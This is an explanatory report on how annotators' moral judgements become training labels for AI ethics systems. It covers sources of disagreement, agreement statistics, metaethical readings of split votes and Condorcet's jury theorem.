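# Moral uncertainty and disagreement in the labels used to train ethical decision systems

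## How moral judgements become training labels

Some AI systems learn ethics from examples. People judge short descriptions of actions, and developers train a model to reproduce their judgements. These judgements often conflict, and nobody can check which are correct the way they can check whether a photograph contains a dog. Developers still have to choose a label to use as the right answer. Choosing that label, and deciding how the finished system should choose when people or moral theories conflict, involves both statistics and moral philosophy.

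In this report, an *item* is a described action or situation that people judge. An *annotator* is a person who judges items, whether a paid crowdworker, a trained specialist or a member of an online forum. A *label* is the judgement attached to an item for training, and it may come from one annotator or combine the judgements of several. The *ground truth* is the label that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. This term can mislead in ethics, because treating a label as correct doesn't guarantee that it is right.

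### Learning from labelled examples

The technique is called supervised learning, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the standard outline. A developer starts with a collection of pairs, each consisting of an item x and its label y. The model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and for each item it returns an estimate ŷ. Where there are two possible answers, the estimate can be a pair of probabilities, say 0.7 for "acceptable" and 0.3 for "wrong". A loss function then measures how far the estimate lies from the label. A common choice is cross-entropy:

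L = −Σ y_c · log ŷ_c

Here c runs over the possible answers, and y_c is 1 for the answer on the label and 0 for the other. If the label is "acceptable", only one term is nonzero and the loss is −log 0.7, or about 0.36 in natural logarithms. An estimate of 0.9 would give a loss of 0.11, and an estimate of 0.3 would give a loss of 1.20. The training algorithm works backwards from the loss to adjust the parameters so that the next estimate is closer to the label, and repeats this over the whole collection. Nothing in this procedure refers to morality, and it would run the same way if the two answers were "dog" and "cat".

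Afterwards the developer tests the model on items that were not in the training data. A model that does well on the training items but badly on the new ones has overfitted, meaning it has fitted the noise in the labels along with the signal. This diagnosis is awkward for moral labels because people dispute whether a dissenting judgement is noise.

### Rules and examples

Programmers can also write ethical principles into a system instead of training it on labels. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines built or designed to behave ethically, starts from a division that Allen and colleagues drew in 2005. In a top-down system, programmers formalise a principle and the machine derives its verdicts from it. A bottom-up system learns from cases, and a hybrid does some of both. Learning from cases is older than today's language models.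 *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) lists among its predecessors GenEth, a 2014 program that learns ethical principles from examples, and a neural network that Guarini trained on cases of killing and allowing to die.

An advantage of rules, as *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) points out, is that a system built on principles can justify its decisions in terms people understand. But someone must first choose a moral theory. Rules can also conflict. "Do not read other people's private messages" and "people may protect themselves against deception" give opposite answers on whether a suspicious spouse may read their partner's messages, so a programmer has to add a third rule to rank the first two. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) adds that a fixed set of rules cannot adapt to an unfamiliar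 situation or to a change in a society's views.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, who trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowd judgements, give two reasons for preferring examples. One is that AI systems struggle to apply abstract rules where principles conflict, as they do over a lie told to spare a loved one's feelings. That reason has weakened. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers had a language model rank answers by applying the company's written rules of behaviour, the Model Spec, and about 80 per cent of the time people agreed with its rankings. (The model's earlier training had included human preferences, so the rules do not deserve all the credit.)

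Developers also use a large body of other people's judgements because it leaves them less room to impose their own. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply that somebody still makes moral choices in deciding whose judgements count, how to elicit them and how to combine them. This seems right, and Jiang and colleagues concede much of it. They doubt that complete neutrality is possible, and they want top-down constraints to correct the prejudices that a crowd shares.

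Developers now use both written rules and human judgements. Language models follow the written rules, but OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it does not want to end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The human judgements come as preference data, in which people rank a model's answers, and safety data, in which annotators mark content as harmful or harmless. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank sets of four answers to value-laden prompts and rate criteria for a good answer. One version of their dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other, while a shorter version keeps at most four compatible ones per prompt. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found disagreement in safety labels too. It compared language models as annotators on the BeaverTails safety dataset, and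 each pair of models conflicted on 10 to 20 per cent of the samples.

### One item, from question to prediction

Take an invented item: *reading a partner's messages because you suspect an affair*. Five annotators judge it. Three answer "acceptable" and two answer "wrong".

The developer's wording of a scenario affects how annotators judge it. If the scenario says only that someone read another person's phone messages, one annotator may picture an unlocked phone on the kitchen table and another may picture someone guessing a passcode at night. The stated motive also matters. Delphi's output is "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". Instructions shape the answers too. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), annotators had to judge each scenario as stated, assume ordinary circumstances, add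 no hypothetical facts, and ignore legality and etiquette unless directly relevant. Under those instructions, an annotator who objected to reading the messages only because it might be illegal would have to change her answer.

The label can also depend on the answer options. If there are only two, an undecided annotator has to pick a side. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gave each scenario to ten annotators and included a "neutral" option, which accounted for 7 per cent of some 23,000 responses. If one of the three people who accepted the snooping was undecided, a neutral option would change the three-to-two majority into a two-to-two tie with one neutral response.

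The question annotators are asked can matter even more than the answer buttons. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 dilemmas. Any two of them agreed on which action was preferable 65 to 69 per cent of the time, giving a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36 across the three. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When they judged what would be best for the person described, kappa was 0.92. A developer could probably get more consistent labels on the messages item by asking whether reading the messages would benefit the suspicious partner, but that would change what the labels measure.

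Five people are also a small sample. If 60 per cent of a population would answer "acceptable", a majority of five people drawn at random from it will still answer "wrong" about 32 per cent of the time. The labels also depend on which population the developer draws from, and Delphi's annotators were mostly educated white Americans. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), students and experts received the same instructions for deciding whether a text moralises. Students answered yes for 23 to 24 per cent of texts, and experts for 38 per cent on average. Those labels concern texts, not actions, and the experts knew the project's definitions better, so the gap partly reflects familiarity. Hiring experts does not eliminate disagreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts disagreed about the safety of AI responses because they worked from different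 frameworks and norms.

Under majority vote, the messages item gets the label "acceptable" and the two objections are not recorded. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* uses the majority label only as a point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth". With an even number of annotators, there may be no majority. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark with ten annotators per item, counts five against five as a tie. Other researchers discard divided items. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) kept a pair of phrases only if at least two thirds of the annotators, in practice four out of five, chose the intended better option. Three out of five is 60 per cent, so such a rule would exclude the messages item. That is sensible for a study that needs clear-cut stimuli, but in a training set it would remove the items on which people disagree.

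A developer can preserve disagreement between annotators by using a *soft label*, which records the share who gave each answer (for example, 0.6 and 0.4), or by storing each annotator's answer separately. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) supports the second approach with evidence that a model can learn how annotators differ, which suggests that their differences are not just noise.

Suppose this developer uses the majority judgement as the label. An estimate of 0.6 for "acceptable" then has a loss of 0.51, and the loss keeps falling as the estimate approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards near-certainty on an item to which two people in five objected. Later, a user asks a new question, such as whether it is acceptable to check a partner's location history because of a suspected affair. The model applies whatever pattern it has learned and returns 0.85 for "acceptable", and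 the application prints "It's acceptable". The user cannot tell that this answer rests partly on an item to which people objected.

### Four kinds of uncertainty and disagreement

The three-to-two split and the model's 0.85 both look like measures of doubt. There are four different things that they could reflect.

*Uncertainty about facts* is the most familiar kind. Annotators may not know, for example, whether there is an affair or whether the couple agreed to share their phones. Baum and Slavkovik call this descriptive uncertainty, and it covers incomplete information about the context, the options and the likely outcomes. Better information can reduce it, and might lead some of the five annotators to agree.

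*Moral disagreement* is a difference between people's moral judgements that would remain if they agreed on the facts and the wording. The five annotators disagree morally if their judgements still differ after they all learn that the affair is real, that the phone was unlocked and that the couple had never discussed privacy. They can disagree in this way even if each of them is entirely sure.

*Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about what is right or which moral theory is correct, as opposed to uncertainty about facts. A person can be morally uncertain without disagreeing with anyone. An annotator might know everything about the couple and still have a *credence* (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 0.55 in a theory that permits the reading and 0.45 in one that forbids it. If she clicks "acceptable", her label looks the same as that of a colleague who has no doubts. Baum and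 Slavkovik define moral uncertainty broadly enough to include a lack of agreement between people, but people can disagree even when each of them is confident. A change of answer doesn't reliably show moral uncertainty either, because one person may judge differently under different working conditions, which is the central problem in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

*Model uncertainty* is a model's uncertainty about how people divide on an item, and more data can reduce it. Two models might both return 0.6 for the messages item. The first was trained on few items about privacy between couples, so the true share of people who would accept the snooping could be as low as 30 per cent or as high as 90. The second was trained on thousands of such items, which consistently indicate a 60–40 division. More labels would improve the first model's estimate but leave the second's unchanged,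 because its 0.6 reflects a real division in the population.

An item of the second sort is a *contested item*, one that would still divide annotators however many were asked. Five answers are too few to establish that an item is contested. Even if 90 per cent of a population found the snooping acceptable, five people drawn at random would split three to two in favour about 7 per cent of the time.

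### What the model is supposed to get right

A *descriptive target* is the aim of predicting how a given group of people would judge a case. An output of 0.6 on the messages item meets this target if 60 per cent of the group would answer "acceptable", whether or not they are right.

A *normative target* is the aim of predicting or doing what is right. An output can miss this target even when every annotator agrees, because a whole group can be mistaken.

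Jiang and colleagues chose to model the moral judgements people make, and released those judgements without endorsing them as correct. But a user who types in a dilemma and reads "it's okay" may well take the output as advice.

### Three families of moral theory

Philosophers usually sort theories of right action into three families, each of which gives different grounds for judging the messages item. In consequentialist theories, of which *utilitarianism* is the best known, whether an action is right depends on its results. A utilitarian compares the total well-being that would follow from reading the messages with the total from leaving them alone, counting both the damage to trust and the value of learning the truth. *Duty-based* ethics, or deontology, holds that some acts are wrong even when they would turn out well. If the partner has a right to private correspondence, suspicion may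 not be enough to override it. *Virtue* ethics is based on character, so a virtue ethicist would consider what an honest and fair-minded partner would do, which might be to ask directly.

The theories differ in form as well as in their verdicts. *Choiceworthiness* is how strongly a theory favours an option, expressed as a number where the theory allows one. Utilitarianism readily provides such numbers, at least in principle. A duty-based theory may forbid reading the messages without giving a number for how much worse that is than some other forbidden act, which makes it hard to weigh the two theories against each other.

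A label does not include the annotator's reasons. Two annotators may both answer "wrong", one thinking of a right to privacy and the other of the quarrel the act would cause. For this reason, *Agreement Is Not Alignment* collected a rationale along with the verdict for some of its items.

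## Why annotators give different moral labels

Suppose the developer contacts the two annotators who answered "wrong" to *reading a partner's messages because you suspect an affair*. One chose that label by mistake, and the other believes that partners have a right to private correspondence. The developer should correct the first label and probably wants to keep the second, even though they are identical.

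Researchers who work with language data call the second sort of difference *human label variation*. *EVADE* (2025), a paper on finding errors in datasets, uses the term for items that annotators label differently but plausibly, and treats annotation error as a separate problem. In ethics, a label can be plausible for many reasons. An annotator may picture a different event from her colleagues, or picture the same event but hold a different principle. More information about the event could change her answer in the first case but not in the second.

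### Slips, gaps and misunderstandings

Slips are the simplest cause. An annotator presses the wrong button, or overlooks the word "suspect" and judges the case as if the affair were certain. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people catch their own mistakes. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In one experiment, a window then showed their choice and let them go back. Participants typically took only five to seven seconds to choose, yet on repeated scenarios they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. A confirmation window won't catch a misreading, because the annotator still believes she chose correctly. Attention checks and a second look will remove many slips of both kinds.

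Missing context is harder to fix. The messages item doesn't specify whether the couple share their passcodes, and annotators may fill this in from their own relationships. Adding the detail should reduce disagreement from this source, but it can also create new disagreement. For example, two annotators might both answer "wrong" because each imagines a guessed passcode, then disagree once they learn that the phone was unlocked.

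Annotators can also agree about what happened but interpret the question differently. Reading the messages might be illegal, rude or morally wrong, and an annotator has to guess which of these the developer means by "wrong". Instructions like those in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, which exclude most questions of legality and etiquette, can help. Careful wording can help too. Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney, which is a different question from whom the participant would give it to. However, some people believe that breaking the law is wrong in itself, or that rudeness is a moral failing because it is disrespectful. These people understand the question, and telling them to ignore law or etiquette makes them leave out part of their moral view.

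### Different beliefs about the facts

Two annotators can understand an item the same way but hold different beliefs about the world. One thinks suspicions of an affair are usually correct, and the other thinks they usually come from jealousy. If both accept the snooping only when it is likely to uncover a real affair, they will give opposite labels despite sharing a moral principle. Evidence about how often such suspicions are correct could lead them to agree, as could an item that stated what the messages revealed.

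*Moral Safety in LLMs* includes a rough test of how much annotators disagree because they expect different consequences. Its annotators chose an action from the dilemma alone, then chose again after reading one bad consequence of each option. If they had disagreed mainly because they expected different consequences, they should have agreed much more in the second round, but kappa rose only from 0.32 to 0.36. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because there were only three annotators, and the consequences were in the same spreadsheet row during the first round, when annotators were simply told not to read them yet.

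The annotators did understand the dilemmas, since each pair agreed 94 to 98 per cent of the time on which option was better for the person described. In one dilemma, a teacher discovers that a colleague, who is also a close friend, is bullying students. Two people may easily see that silence would be better for the friend but disagree on the harder question of how much loyalty the teacher owes a friend who behaves like this.

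### Different weights and different principles

People who share values can weigh them differently. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to choose which of two patients should receive a transplant. In one pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited seven years, two more than A, and could work more hours after the transplant. About 63 per cent of the choices went to A. Presumably most participants thought that years of life and time on the waiting list both mattered. The disagreement almost vanished when one patient had a large advantage in the features that people cared about most. In 99 per cent of choices, participants picked a patient who would gain 20 years over one who would gain five.

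Some annotators hold a principle that no amount of benefit can override. A developer can detect such a principle by raising the stakes in the item. For example, two annotators might both label it "wrong" to snoop through someone's private messages. As the stakes rise, an annotator who weighs privacy against other values will eventually accept the snooping, perhaps when the messages would reveal a planned assault, while one who thinks private correspondence is inviolable will answer "wrong" every time.

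Annotators who understand both the item and the question can still label it differently because they weigh moral considerations differently or hold different principles. These are moral disagreements in the strict sense, so better instructions and fuller context won't remove them. Removing slips and misreadings may even make them easier to see.

### Culture and politics

Culture can affect an annotator's assumptions as well as her values. Where couples usually share a phone, people may expect little privacy from their partners. Annotators from two countries might then give opposite labels to the messages item even though they agree that people should respect each other's reasonable expectations. The developer could resolve this disagreement by stating the local custom in the item, but that would not help if the annotators disagreed about whether spouses may keep any secrets from each other.

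The best-known data on cultural differences come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In 2018, Awad and colleagues published results from about 40 million decisions made in 233 countries and territories. On average, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied between three broad clusters of countries, which the researchers named Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster. The visitors were volunteers, so they don't represent their countries. National averages also don't show disagreement within a country, which may matter more to a developer who recruits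 all their annotators from one place.

### The same person, asked again

The same annotator can also answer the same question differently at different times. Boerstler and colleagues ran two experiments, with 30 and 82 participants, over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions swapped and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. On the controversial pairs, participants gave their less frequent answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent or less on the uncontroversial pairs in the second experiment. They were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, whose work the paper cites, found that 8 to 20 per cent of participants changed their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some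 people to save others.

The pair with patients A and B suggests that this inconsistency explains only part of the split between annotators. If two different participants each give one answer, they will differ almost half the time (2 × 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.47). A rough calculation from the reported average and spread of consistency implies that two answers from the same participant would differ about one time in five. These two figures would be equal if everyone had been choosing A with a probability of 63 per cent, so participants also had stable differences that lasted through the two weeks.

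Some of the inconsistency may come from people changing their minds. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and found that the models' predictions differed significantly, which suggests that some participants changed how they decided. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a design that can help to distinguish real change from noise. Its 1,227 participants took part in five sessions with up to three days between them, and judged six repeated kidney scenarios twice within each session. A person who gives opposite answers within one session has probably not revised their moral views. A real change is more likely if they are consistent within each session but switch answers over several days.

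Framing produces another kind of instability. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Some versions added vivid descriptions of the victims' suffering, and support for breaking the rule rose by 10.5 percentage points. Versions that spelled out the benefits raised it by 8.3 points. The largest rise, 12.2 points, came from replacing strangers with someone close, such as the person's own family. That change is arguably more than framing, because many people think that they have special duties to their families. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma, so these figures compare different groups of people and don't record individuals changing their answers. (Nearly all of the 22 language models in the same study also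 shifted towards breaking the rule.)

Instructions can't do much to reduce inconsistency or framing effects. A developer can reduce both by repeating questions to the same person and varying the wording, but this costs more. Most surveys of moral preferences for AI systems ask each question only once.

### What agreement statistics measure

*Raw agreement* is the share of label pairs on an item that match. Five annotators produce ten pairs of labels per item. On the messages item they split three to two, so six pairs (3 × 2) differ and four match, giving a raw agreement of 0.4.

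Raw agreement can be high by luck. Suppose that two annotators ignore the items and each click "acceptable" 90 per cent of the time. They will still agree on 82 per cent of the items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of labels on the same item that differ. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, the share of pairs that would differ if drawn at random from all the labels in the dataset. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. It can also be used when some labels are missing, because it gives each item's pairs a weight that depends on how many people judged the item.

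Here is a small invented dataset with five annotators.

| Item | "Acceptable" | "Wrong" | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a partner's messages because you suspect an affair | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Reading a postcard that your partner left on the table | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading a partner's messages to find material for blackmail | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Checking a partner's location because they are hours late | 4 | 1 | 4 |

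Of the 40 pairs within items, 10 differ, so D_o is 0.25 and raw agreement is 0.75. The whole dataset has 12 "acceptable" labels and 8 "wrong" ones. These 20 labels make 190 possible pairs, of which 12 × 8 = 96 differ, so D_e is about 0.505. Alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.505, or about 0.51.

If we replace the blackmail item with *reading a partner's messages aloud because they asked you to*, which all five annotators find acceptable, the number of differing pairs within items is still 10, so raw agreement remains 0.75. But there are now 17 "acceptable" labels and only 3 "wrong" ones, so just 51 of the 190 possible pairs differ, D_e falls to 0.268, and alpha drops to 0.07. The annotators are just as careful as before, but alpha falls because "wrong" is now a rare answer, so less disagreement is expected by chance.

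A low alpha also doesn't show why annotators disagreed, and neither does a low kappa. The two "wrong" labels on the messages item would add the same six pairs to the alpha calculation whether both annotators had misclicked, pictured a guessed passcode, or believed in an absolute right to privacy.

### The Moral Foundations corpora

Several large datasets let researchers study disagreement among trained annotators. The datasets use moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each with an opposing vice. Annotators decide which of these a text expresses, not whether anyone acted rightly, so two annotators with identical moral views could still disagree about what a text means. The datasets are therefore only indirect evidence about moral disagreement.

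For the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) collected 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter and Hurricane Sandy. At least three undergraduates labelled each tweet. The original article reports 13 annotators, but later papers report 23. The annotators attended repeated training sessions, and early on they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. But the researchers warned that too much emphasis on agreement could inflate it artificially and suppress natural variation. They told annotators to aim for consistency, but not to use shortcuts that would make them match their colleagues at the expense of their own judgement.

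The Twitter annotators' kappas were fairly low, which the researchers had expected because each moral category is rare. They also computed a version of kappa that adjusts for rare answers, and by that measure agreement looked reasonably high. With two possible answers, the adjusted figure is twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives 0.5 for both versions of the invented dataset above. The same labels could therefore be used to call the annotators reliable or unreliable, depending on which figure is cited.

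*Learning Moral Diversity* computed alpha for each foundation in the Twitter corpus and found low to moderate agreement on all five. Agreement was noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. The paper attributes this to the first three being more subjective, since people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness but fewer endorse the others.

Rarity may also be part of the explanation. Annotators found purity or its opposite in only 9 per cent of their judgements, and loyalty and authority in about 14 per cent each, compared with 19 per cent for fairness and 20 per cent for care. The three rarest foundations also have the lowest alphas, and the invented dataset shows how rarity alone can lower alpha. Subjectivity probably still matters, since the paper's models of individual annotators improved predictions most on the same three foundations.

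The corpus is limited as evidence about people in general, because a more politically mixed group of annotators might have labelled the same tweets quite differently. Of the 13 annotators for whom Hoover and colleagues report political views, ten were to the left of centre and two to the right. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the importance of care at 3.67 on average and purity at 1.46.

Falk and Lapesa (2025) report in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* that the annotators of a similar corpus of about 16,000 Reddit posts had detailed guidelines but were also encouraged to follow their own intuition. For *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead had three trained students label 25,671 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, then discuss the posts on which they disagreed to reach a consensus. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged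 from 0.92 for posts about protecting animals to 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods. If kappa was computed after the students discussed the posts, some of that agreement came from the discussion. Cao and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to subjective judgement and partly to the language, because the meaning of a Chinese sentence often depends on tone and context.

Falk and Lapesa tested how well features of the text, such as length, emotional tone and irony, predicted disagreement between annotators. The features explained about 18 per cent of the variation in disagreement across tweets, 10 per cent across Reddit posts, and 3 per cent across arguments labelled for human values. Complexity was the strongest predictor. In the two moral foundations corpora (the tweets and Reddit posts), irony was associated with more disagreement and personal stories with less. Falk and Lapesa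 suggest that tweets are harder to label because they are short and full of references that need background knowledge, while the arguments were better written and came with stricter guidelines.

Because the study had no information about the annotators, the other 82 per cent for tweets combines the effects of their values, their mistakes and any ambiguity that the features failed to capture. Treating all of it as moral disagreement would be a mistake.

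### Telling error, ambiguity and moral disagreement apart

A developer who can't investigate every item can start with those likely to divide people. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, trained models to predict from the text of an argument whether four annotators would disagree about the values behind it. For example, one annotator connected the argument that a multi-party system would bring in "many new and fresh ideas" with equal opportunities for everyone, while another connected it with achievement and personal security. The best model had an average F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged arguments that divided the annotators with the share of divisive arguments that the model found. Because the model could predict disagreements from the text, they can't all have been random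 misclicks. But confusing sentences also cause predictable errors, so a flagged item still needs investigation.

The cheapest next step is to ask all the annotators again after a delay, including the three who answered "acceptable", with the answer buttons in a different order. If the developer questions only the two dissenters, any slips among the majority will go unnoticed and the labels will shift towards consensus. A person who reverses her answer may have made a mistake the first time, or she may find the case difficult, as many of the kidney participants did. A third judgement will help to show which.

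Asking annotators for their reasons is more informative. Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tested this on a task with no moral content, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. On one item, four explanations supported "contradicts" and one supported "follows". The annotator who had written the explanation for "follows" no longer accepted it, so the researchers counted that label as an error. On another item, other annotators accepted an explanation that its author rejected, and the researchers counted that label as an error too.

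It seems right to let the annotator's own verdict decide, especially in ethics. If colleagues could veto an explanation, the two people who object to snooping would lose their labels simply because the other three disagreed. But people often judge by intuition and find their reasons afterwards, so an annotator may reject a poor explanation of a view she still holds. A developer should therefore ask her separately whether she stands by the label and whether she stands by the explanation.

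A developer can often tell from annotators' reasons what context to add. If one dissenter explains that he imagined a guessed passcode, the developer can specify that the phone was unlocked and ask everyone again. If he then changes his answer, the original split was at least partly due to ambiguity. It is best to change one detail at a time and keep the wording neutral. Sauter and Schirmer found that emotional language can move people's answers by ten points without altering the events, and a developer might mistake that shift for a resolved ambiguity. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, stating the consequences barely improved agreement, so a developer should not expect extra context to settle most dilemmas.

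Finally, deliberation can change the labels annotators give. Annotators who talk to each other can point out overlooked words or supply missing facts, but they can also pressure a lone dissenter into agreeing. Hoover and colleagues limited discussion to the early stages of annotation, and Cao and colleagues used it to settle the labels. Neither corpus provides much evidence on how often people in such discussions are persuaded and how often they merely give in. A developer can get some evidence by collecting private labels before and after the discussion and asking everyone who switched why they did. An answer such as "I hadn't noticed that it was only a suspicion" suggests that the original label was an error. If the annotator says "everyone else seemed sure," the developer has a reason to keep the original label.

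The discussion doesn't have to end in consensus. Homayounirad and colleagues point to theories of deliberative democracy in which people manage moral disagreement by giving reasons and respecting each other, without forcing agreement. Suppose the five annotators have all judged the messages item twice, know the phone was unlocked, and have heard one another's arguments, but still split three to two. Moral disagreement is then the best explanation. The developer would still need to give the clarified item to a larger group to establish that it is contested.

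## What a contested label is evidence of

Suppose the developer asks a thousand people to label the clarified item about reading a partner's messages. They all know that the phone was unlocked, and 600 answer "acceptable" while 400 answer "wrong". The developer now has good evidence that the item is contested, but may not have learned anything about whether reading the messages is ethical.

### Predicting people and judging actions

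Under a descriptive target, the model should predict the split itself, so there is no need to treat the 400 objectors as mistaken. The best output is 0.6, and an output of 0.95 is a large error even though it favours the majority answer. Such a prediction is always about particular people at a particular time. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that even a good model of moral labels could at best match a poll of the population that supplied them, taken at the time of labelling.

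If the target is normative, the thousand judgements are conflicting evidence about whether it is right to read the messages. The developer can't treat the 60 per cent as a 0.6 probability that it is. If 600 out of 1,000 witnesses say that a traffic light was green, the probability that it was green depends on how well they could see it. A majority of that size would make green almost certain if each witness had a separate and fairly good view, but it would show very little if they all saw the same misleading reflection in a shop window.

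Talat and colleagues say that most people in some parts of Europe support discrimination against Roma people. A model that predicted this support would meet a descriptive target but not a normative one, and anyone who took its output as moral guidance would be misled.

The word "normative" causes some confusion here. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), the preprint that introduced Delphi, notes that social scientists also use it for whatever most people do. Smoking in enclosed spaces was once normative in that sense. In "normative target", the word has the sense philosophers use.

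### Four readings of a three-to-two split

The labels' value as moral evidence depends partly on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. Three of the original five annotators accepted the snooping, and four of the main positions in metaethics give different accounts of the five annotators' judgements.

*Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If there is a fact about whether reading the messages is wrong, then either the three annotators who called it acceptable or the two who called it wrong are mistaken. Realists don't expect everyone to agree, since people also disagree about difficult questions in history and physics. But they need to explain why moral disagreement lasts so long among informed people. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people's different ways of life explain the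 variety of moral codes better than faulty perception of objective values does. Realists usually reply that self-interest and bad arguments distort moral judgements more than they distort judgements about subjects like chemistry.

*Relativists* hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as the practices of a culture. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, notes that on a cultural version of this view, two members of the same culture can still disagree about a moral fact, whereas people from different cultures may both be speaking truly. So if the five annotators share a culture, one side has misjudged that culture's standards, and a survey of its members would be good evidence of which side. The descriptive and normative targets are then nearly the same. If the annotators come from two cultures, merging their labels combines judgments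 relative to different standards, and the result may be correct for neither culture.

*Expressivists* think that calling an act wrong primarily expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't describe a fact about the act. Charles Stevenson called a conflict between such attitudes a disagreement in attitude, which can continue after people agree on all the facts. On this view, the labels are direct evidence of what the annotators approve of, and it is hard to see what it would mean for an annotator to be "70 per cent reliable". Some expressivists, notably Simon Blackburn, argue that we can still talk about moral truth and error, because we can criticise attitudes as ignorant, partial or callous. An expressivist developer can therefore say that the minority is right, but would be taking a moral side by saying so.

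*Constructivists* hold that moral truths are the principles people would arrive at by reasoning in a suitable way. On this view, the annotators' first reactions are starting points for that reasoning, and their three-to-two split is weak evidence of the right answer until they have done it. Constructivists disagree about how much agreement the reasoning would produce. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to the same basic moral principles. Sharon Street thinks the result depends on the values a person starts with, so the five annotators could all reason well and still disagree.

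Jiang and colleagues decline to choose between moral realism and its rivals. They suggest that a realist could treat pooled judgements like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses is often closer than a typical single guess. Someone who denies that there are objective moral truths could treat the same judgements as a first draft of the morality that people construct. This neutrality is reasonable for a project that only predicts judgements, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to use the majority label as evidence of what is right, because the marble analogy only works if there is a correct answer to estimate.

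### Do majorities track moral truth?

The best-known argument for trusting majorities is a theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. It applies to a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two assumptions: every voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. The probability that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right then rises toward 1 as the group grows.

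For five annotators, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.7, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of the five annotators are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With eleven annotators, the figure rises to 92 per cent. The theorem also implies that when p is below 0.5, adding annotators makes the merged label less likely to be right. If p is 0.4, a majority of five is right only 32 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven only 25 per cent.

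The 84 per cent is an average over all the ways five people might vote, and the vote on the messages item is among the least favourable. If p is 0.7 and the two answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds in favour of the majority after a three-to-two vote are p³(1 − p)² to p²(1 − p)³, or p to 1 − p. The majority is therefore right with a probability of 0.7, the same as a single annotator, because two of its votes cancel the two dissenting votes. A unanimous vote would have raised the probability to about 0.99.

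The assumption that annotators judge independently is the first to fail. Annotators who never meet can still make the same mistake because something in their common background influences them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes such as shared evidence, shared concepts and shared conditions like noise or heat. A shared upbringing is another. Five people who grew up hearing that married couples have no secrets will tend to accept the snooping, and if that belief is mistaken, each of them is likely to be wrong.

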